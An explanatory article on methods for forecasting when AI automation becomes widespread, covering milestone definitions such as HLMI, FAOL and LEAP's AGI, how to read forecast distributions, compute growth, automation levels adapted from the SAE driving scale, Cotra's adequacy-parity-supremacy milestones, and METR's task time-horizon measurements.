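# Methods for forecasting when general AI automation becomes widespread

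## What a forecast of AI automation predicts

Forecasts of AI automation predict when artificial intelligence will be able to do most human work, and when it will actually be doing it. AI researchers, economists, AI companies and professional forecasters all publish such dates, which differ by decades. They differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI improves, and partly because people use the same name for different events. The most common such name is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose label for AI that matches people across a wide range of work. Anyone making or judging a forecast therefore has to start by identifying the event being forecast. Forecasters call an event a milestone once it is defined well enough to put a date on.

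### Capability, cost and adoption

AI automates a kind of paid work in three stages. First, an AI system can do the work. Then, perhaps the same week or perhaps years later, a system can do it for less money than a person would charge. Finally, AI does most of that work in ordinary firms and offices. The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing most of it.

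AI agents can cost much more per hour of human work replaced when they do software tasks near the limit of their ability. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, uses a chart by METR, a research group that measures how long software tasks take a human expert and then sets AI agents the same tasks. Ord divided what a model spends on a task by the hours a human would need, and compared the result with the $120 an hour that a human engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at the task length where it was most economical, but $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could finish half the time. The OpenAI prices were probably rough estimates, and Ord suspects they are several times too high, so o3 may not have cost more than a person. But xAI's Grok 4 shows the same pattern, rising from 40 cents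 to $13 an hour, and models set capability records at the expensive end of their range.

Cost also depends on how accurate the work has to be. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can buy as much AI accuracy as it likes. Each further gain costs more than the last, because models improve with diminishing returns to data and computing power. The firm therefore often saves most by automating only part of the work and paying a person to handle what the AI gets wrong or cannot settle. When the model was applied to 420 visual tasks, a single firm would save money by automating work that accounted for only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks. The share rises sharply if one supplier spreads the development cost over every firm with the same task. The 11% is a poor guide to language models, which cover far more kinds of work. But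 for them too, there is no single date when AI becomes cheaper than a person, because that depends on how many users share the cost.

AI could also do, or at least speed up, some work that it mostly doesn't do yet. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic compared two measures across US occupations: an older set of ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task, and records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks were rated as ones a model could speed up this much, while actual use covered 33%. Authorising drug refills, for instance, has the top rating, yet Anthropic's researchers had never observed Claude doing it. They attribute the gap to legal limits, missing software, the need for human checks and weaknesses of the models. The 61-point gap doesn't measure the adoption lag, because doubling workers'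 speed falls far short of replacing them and the usage figure leaves out every other company's AI.

Some forecasters who seem to disagree about AI are predicting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will visibly change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

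### HLMI, FAOL and the LEAP definition of AGI

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a milestone used in a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research organisation AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore anything where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI does not require that anybody uses the machines.

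The same survey's question about occupations concerns full automation of labour (FAOL), which is also defined by feasibility. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people.

The respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, about 70 years later, although the two are nearly equivalent by definition. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raised two possible explanations that concern the definitions. Respondents may consider physical handling when they think of an occupation but overlook it when they think of a task. Or they may take FAOL to mean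 that employers have adopted the machines, contrary to the wording of the question.

That second misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. They also list an older definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so readers have to check which definition a writer is using.

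The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. LEAP is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one who is better than 90% of colleagues, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

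| | HLMI | FAOL | AGI as LEAP defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Human yardstick | Human workers, no percentile | Human workers, no percentile | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Below the human cost | Below the human cost | Up to five times the human cost |
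| State of the technology | Machines can do it | Machines could be built to do it | A system is on the market |
| Widespread use | Not necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |

The cost row matters because AGI in the LEAP sense could arrive while it is still too expensive for most routine office work, and employers would then keep their staff until the price fell. HLMI can't arrive before it is cheap enough to replace workers, but it also requires machines that can do physical work, such as rewiring a house.

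High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires AI to be able to do every task, so its arrival date depends on the hardest one. AI might perform most of an economy's work for years before it can do the remaining tasks. Widespread automation could therefore come before HLMI, even though AI must be able to do any single task before it is adopted for that task.

### Reading a date

A careful forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never will. Here is an invented forecast, dated the end of 2026.

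| Milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | 15% |
| 2030 | 8% | 23% |
| 2031 | 10% | 33% |
| 2032 | 7% | 40% |
| 2033–2034 | 10% | 50% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2075 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2034. Percentiles work the same way: the 25th falls during 2031 and the 75th at the end of 2045, so this forecaster puts half of the probability between those two dates. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2031. Yet the forecaster sees only a 33% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2031. Mode and median separate like this because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can be late by almost any amount. (An average date is no help at all, since "never" has no date to average.)

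Journalists have mistakenly compared different statistics from AI forecasts. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control around that year. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a co-author, explained that 2027 was the modal prediction of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median had already moved to 2028. When the group released a new forecasting model in December 2025, The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared the old mode with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date is not a mode, and generally not the median of the model's results either. It was also based on the inputs of a colleague, Eli Lifland, rather than Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project corrected the comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed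 since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Conditions cause as much trouble. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to date HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They attached no such assumption to FAOL. Someone who fears a great war this century should give a lower probability of HLMI by 2047 than their survey answer, because the survey told them to set the war aside. The general rule is

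P(arrival by year *t*) = P(condition holds) × P(arrival by *t* if it holds) + P(condition fails) × P(arrival by *t* if it fails).

In the LEAP forecast of April and May 2026, panellists first gave a probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put it at 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. By 2065 the unconditional chance is about 60%, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. These products are approximate, since multiplying one group median by another does not give exactly what the typical panellist believes.

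Survey medians come from an average of curves fitted to respondents' answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution (a standard shape for waiting times) to each set of three points, and averaged the resulting curves. The headline year is where the averaged curve crosses 50%. The averaged curve's width therefore combines each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement among respondents.

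### Training compute and doubling time

Several forecasting methods rest on quantities that grow exponentially, meaning by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The most important is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters count it in FLOP, each a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI with figures as of November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

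If a quantity starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches *C*₀ × *g*^*t* after *t* years and doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. With *g* = 5, the doubling time is 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years, which matches the 5.2 months that Epoch AI reports. At that rate, training compute grows about 10,000-fold in less than six years.

If a milestone needs *F* times today's training compute, and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is ln *F* / ln *g* years. A thousandfold increase therefore takes 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth. It would take 7.5 years if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. At fivefold growth, setting the target ten times too low makes the forecast date only 1.4 years too early. For distant targets, an error in the growth rate can shift the date by much more.

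### What each family of methods can date

Most methods address capability, and fewer address deployment or economic change, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Automation levels define milestones as ordered steps for how much a machine does and how much a person must supervise. They can describe either capability or use, and one example is Ajeya Cotra's scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy. Time-horizon extrapolation measures the length of tasks AI can complete and extends the trend to a capability milestone such as the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Biological anchors start from the computing power of brains or of evolution and estimate when developers could afford as much for training. This method also dates capability, and it considers the cost of building the system, not the price of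 a day of its work.

Forecasters who argue from history use a reference class, a set of past cases such as earlier technologies, to infer how soon a comparable advance in capability might come. Surveys and forecasting panels can address any event, provided the question defines it and respondents read the question as written.

Adoption studies are the only family of methods focused on use, and they estimate how long people and firms take to start using a technology once it works. A forecast of when AI will do most human work therefore usually needs two estimates, one of when AI will be capable of the work and one of the lag before it is adopted. Adding the two medians tends to give too early a date, because both distributions typically have long tails on the late side.

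## Levels of automation borrowed from driving

Automation levels let forecasters define and date the many stages between AI that helps with a job and AI that does it alone. Engineers used such levels long before modern AI. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is for cars, and several scales for AI in general resemble it.

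### The six driving levels

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The standard divides driving into controlling the car's steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. It doesn't count choosing the destination or the time of travel as part of driving.

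| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person on call | Limited |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
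| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Whatever a typical driver could manage |

A car with automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0, because the system acts only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is at Level 1. At Level 2 the system steers as well, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road, so the driver has to keep watching.

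At Level 3, the person may stop watching but has to respond to an alert. Suppose a system that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle. It alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over. If one of its parts fails, it might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the hard shoulder and call for help, even if everyone on board is asleep.

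The last column covers the operational design domain, SAE International's term for the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. These conditions can include road type, district, speed, weather and time of day. Features at Levels 1 to 4 have a limited domain. A Level 5 system has to drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled person could, though it may stop and wait out a blizzard that a human couldn't drive through either. A taxi that drives itself flawlessly but only within one city centre is therefore at Level 4.

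A level means little unless the domain is also stated, because two Level 4 systems can differ enormously. Driverless airport shuttles, which run on their own enclosed tracks, have been at Level 4 for decades. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build than such a shuttle.

The levels also apply to features, so one car can operate at several levels. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

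### Scales for AI in general

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, hoped to give AI researchers the kind of common language that the driving levels gave car makers. They kept the numbering from 0 to 5 but changed what the numbers measure. A driving level records the division of work between person and machine. A level of AGI records how well the machine performs compared with people:

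| Level of AGI | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system has to reach the level's threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The general systems of 2024 reached only Emerging. LEAP's definition of AGI, which uses a 90th-percentile professional as its standard, is close to a general Expert.

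This scheme has a separate scale for supervision, on which AI rises from a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to an independent agent. Forecasters can therefore estimate separately when AI will reach a given level of ability and when it will reach a given level of independence, which the driving levels don't allow.

The division into narrow and general AI roughly corresponds to the operational design domain in driving, but is much cruder. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced it with five degrees of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, these depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are.

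The percentiles are also a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of ways to judge whether AGI has arrived, concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. Someone has to choose the tasks and the people for comparison, and there is no fixed procedure for making that choice or changing it later. Using an exam can make the choice look easier than it is. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* gives the example of the American bar exam, whose questions need only information from the exam booklet. Practising law also takes memory, long chains of reasoning and a habit of sticking to known facts, so a model could outscore 90% of candidates and still be a poor lawyer.

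The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates individual abilities instead of whole AI systems. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, consist of nine scales. Three cover vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and memory, and critical thinking, which includes monitoring one's own thoughts. On each scale, Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages for a search engine, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Reaching Level 5 on all nine scales is one possible definition of human-level general intelligence.

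Like the driving scale, the indicators have a small number of levels that differ in kind and are described in words a non-specialist can follow, but they leave out supervision. They also describe the state of the art across all systems, so high ratings for language and vision might belong to different systems. Few formal tests exist for abilities such as creativity and social interaction, so experts use their judgement where tests are missing. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so Level 3 on one isn't necessarily equivalent to Level 3 on another. The OECD fixed the published ratings in November 2024. AI changes quickly enough that, two years later, the definitions of the levels are more useful to a forecaster than the ratings.

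*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the scale most similar to the driving one, defining each level by the role left for the user. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing the web or running code. The paper illustrates each level with the same agent and the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

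1. The user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked.
2. The user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. The user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but can't take over directly.
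4. The user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature on an important decision.
5. The user is an *observer*. The agent writes the whole report, and the user can read its activity log or switch it off.

The developer alone sets the level in this example, since the model, the tools and the request stay the same. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can run at a high level on a simple task. A prediction that most office agents will have human observers by 2030 therefore depends on what developers will choose and customers will accept, as well as on what the technology can do.

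Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's capability. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at the observer level. If not, the tester runs the tasks again while giving approvals, then again while giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold. This test would suit forecasting better than the developer's own label because testers could repeat it on each new model.

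*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) adapts the driving levels to robots. Its scale runs from reliably performing one task, such as grasping an object, to meeting a wide range of everyday human needs.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote about a recurring argument in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The writer Dean Ball had argued that AGI had more or less arrived with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, at any rate by OpenAI's standard of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra and others disagreed, and she called for clearer milestones.

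She supplied some later that year in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, also in Planned Obsolescence. Her milestones depend on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. In every major sector so far, output would fall to zero. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval farms did, but the machines would stand idle with nobody to run them.

*Adequacy* is the point at which machines alone could produce something, however slowly. *Parity* is the point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would raise output. *Y* is output with people and AI both at work, and the last column gives invented figures for a sector where *Y* is 100.

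| Milestone | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *Y*(no people) > 0 | 1 without people, 40 without AI |
| Parity | *Y*(no people) > *Y*(no AI) | 60 without people, 58 without AI |
| Supremacy | *Y*(no people) > *Y* | 102 without people, 5 without AI |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, yet farming hasn't reached adequacy, let alone parity. Even after parity, people would probably be better than AI at many parts of the work. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who tries to help a chess computer makes its play worse unless they agree with every move.

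The driving scale has no equivalent of supremacy, since its highest level requires only that a car manage the roads a typical driver could. Cotra's milestones also each cover a whole sector, so no company can reach one by choosing easy conditions.

She gets six milestones by applying them to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all others. AI production includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She thought AI research was likely to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked to learn that it already had. She expected parity in research to take another couple of years, and supremacy to follow within a year of parity, because millions of AI researchers would then be at work instead of thousands of people.

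Her median dates are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, according to Ryan Greenblatt in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt's own medians for similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034, although his version of the second also requires AI to be able to win wars.

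The typical wait for the second step is probably shorter than the two and a half years between Cotra's medians, because of the same long tails that make the sum of two medians too early a date. In Greenblatt's forecast, for example, the medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms top experts at essentially all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the next step to take only about a year and three-quarters.

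Production adequacy is close to what Cotra elsewhere calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. She expects AI to learn physical skills from far less data once it has taken over AI research, after which the main job would be to build enough robots and other machinery. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee believes it might never happen. Her production dates are therefore much more open to dispute than her definitions.

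Cotra warns that a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Greenblatt uses the same phrase for a slowdown of about 5%. He gives full automation in his sense a 26% chance by the end of 2028, compared with 30% for parity.

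The milestones are also hard to observe. No company will fire its researchers as a test, and Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Parity is somewhat easier to estimate. A company could compare how much work gets done when its AI tools are down with how much its agents do while staff are away for a holiday, though a few days is too short to reveal problems that take weeks to build up.

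### A bookkeeper's job, task by task

A level describes one activity, and a job usually contains several. When the driving levels are adapted to bookkeeping, software at Level 2 does the task and a person checks every item. At Level 3 the software also does the checking, but a person has to step in when prompted. At Level 4 the software handles its own failures, for instance by setting a doubtful invoice aside without disturbing the rest of the accounts. At Level 5 it can do this for any client a competent bookkeeper would take on.

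The hours and levels here are invented. In the "narrow" column, the client has one currency, electronic invoices and regular suppliers. The "open" column covers any client, including those with cash sales and unsorted paper receipts.

| Task | Hours a week | Level, narrow | Level, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Matching payments to bank statements | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Running payroll | 6 | 3 | 2 |
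| Chasing late payments | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Preparing monthly accounts | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Under narrow conditions, 18 of the 40 hours (45%) need no supervision. Under open conditions, all 40 hours need supervision. The software is the same in both columns, so a vendor could quote 45% and a sceptic zero, and both would be right.

To estimate the effect on the whole occupation, a forecaster also needs to know how common the narrow conditions are. If clients who meet them account for 60% of all bookkeeping hours, the software can do 0.6 × 45%, or 27%, of the occupation's work without supervision. If the developers then teach it to read paper receipts, and its domain grows to cover 90% of hours, the share rises to about 40%, although no task has moved up a level. Much of the progress in automation could come from widening the conditions under which software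 works, and a forecaster who tracks only the levels would miss it.

Averaging the levels can hide work that people still do. Weighted by hours, the narrow column averages 3.05, which sounds like a job where a person only waits on call, but someone still has to check the monthly accounts and handle most of each dispute. FAOL requires machines to be able to take over the whole occupation, so it depends on the hardest task rather than the average. SAE International rules out fractional levels for its own scale because a "Level 2.5" would blur who is responsible for what.

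Conditions can be legal as well as technical. If the law required an accountant to approve every invoice, invoice recording would drop to Level 2 in practice, even if the software could do it alone.

*The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, a later OECD paper, calculates the gap between AI's ratings on the nine indicators and the abilities each occupation requires. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities for the job. This method is easier to apply to hundreds of occupations than a list of tasks, and the OECD intends it to help assess AI's effects over the next five to ten years. But turning the gap into a date would require an estimate of how fast it is closing.

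### Levels as forecasting tools

The driving levels have been in use since 2014, long enough to show how a scale works as a forecasting tool. Plotting the levels reached by 2020 and extending the line would have predicted a Level 5 car in April 2023, but none appeared. Tesla released Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, in October 2015. Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, reached Level 4 in October 2020, when it opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix. That is two levels in five years, which would put Level 5 two and a half years later.

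The calculation fails because the level numbers are only labels. Going from Level 2 to Level 3 means giving the car the job of watching the road, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 means removing every restriction on where and when it can drive. These steps need not be equally hard. SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a higher number doesn't imply better technology or later arrival. The levels of AGI and the OECD's scales do run from easier to harder, but the sizes of their steps are also unknown and probably unequal.

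Developers can also skip levels. Google's engineers tested a motorway feature that relied on the driver to take over, but test users stopped paying attention. The engineers dropped the feature and aimed for Level 4 instead. Honda released the first approved Level 3 car in March 2021, months after Waymo opened its driverless Level 4 service. A forecaster who waited for Level 3 before expecting Level 4 would have predicted Level 4 too late.

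The dates that companies announced did poorly too.

| Prediction | Made in | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2012 | 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents could ride from 2017 with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public in 2020 |
| Ford: a Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service | 2016 | 2021 | A few test cars carried passengers in Miami from December 2021, with safety drivers; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
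| Elon Musk, Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | End of 2017 | The trip did not take place |
| Elon Musk, Tesla: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee on board |

By the middle of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The technology worked, but it spread one district at a time. These services are all at Level 4, and adding a city enlarges the domain in which the cars can drive themselves but doesn't change the level.

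These four predictions are famous partly because they failed, and the people who made them had cars or shares to sell, so the predictions are weak evidence of how far off an independent forecaster would have been. But they do show how easily someone can mistake an impressive demonstration for a service that is nearly ready. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives one reason for the delay. Developers have to test a self-driving car in real conditions to find the failures it can learn from. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. The argument applies to any AI whose mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. It applies less to work that a computer can check easily, such as much of programming.

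The best argument for levels is that they make such predictions easier to check. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars in which nobody is currently driving, and cars that do any part of the driving. Brin's prediction, for example, came true on time if a safety driver is allowed, and about three years late if not. Ford named a level, a kind of service and a year, and added that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals, so it is clear that its prediction failed. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes a developer's statement of level and domain as a promise to the public about what a feature can do.

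With several levels, a forecaster can also be judged before the final milestone arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a prediction but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions, would have been better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that it is harder to move the goalposts with a series of levels than with a single yes-or-no definition of AGI.

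A level's name alone is not enough to determine whether a forecast came true. SAE International states that a feature's level reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do, and that no complete set of tests can establish it. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits ready to intervene. Read strictly, a forecast of "Level 4 cars on public roads by 2018" could therefore come true even if every car had a test driver.

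A forecaster can avoid this by replacing the label with facts about the work, the conditions and the human role that an outsider could check. For robotaxis, the prediction might be that by the end of 2030 a company will sell rides to the public in at least 30 US cities, in snow as well as sunshine, with no human driver on board or driving remotely. For bookkeeping, it might be that by the same date a product on sale will record invoices and paper receipts for any small firm, with fewer errors than a qualified bookkeeper and nobody checking individual entries. The forecaster still needs other evidence to estimate the probability, because a level contains no information about how fast AI is approaching it.

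## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who have chosen a milestone still need to know how fast AI is approaching it. Scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide because models soon reach the top of each test, and the next test has a different scale. METR, a research group that compares AI agents with human experts on software tasks, measures each task by how long an expert needs to do it, a scale that covers a wider range of ability. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

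A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

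### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. A computer can score attempts at every task. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

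METR then timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and use other tools. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, METR set the pass mark at a level representing human performance.

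To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

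*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that led the field when they came out. It fits a straight line, ln *h* = *a* + *b* × date, which corresponds to exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / *b*.

### Recovering the slope for GPT-5

METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 / 25)^*β* = 4, and

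*β* = ln 4 / ln(137 / 25) = 1.386 / 1.701 = 0.81.

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 2^−0.81, or 0.57. Its chance of completing an eight-hour task is about 26%. The formula also gives a 95% horizon of a little under four minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but these last two figures are unreliable. One of the first paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length bracket. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

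The 80% horizon is more reliable, but it isn't independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve, which is described by only two numbers. METR (2026) gave an example in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, although it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the altered results were better, because the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

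The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore couldn't count on success from retrying a failed task.

### Doubling times in the first two task suites

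On the first suite, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, which METR added to the results in April 2025. That is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The trend line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

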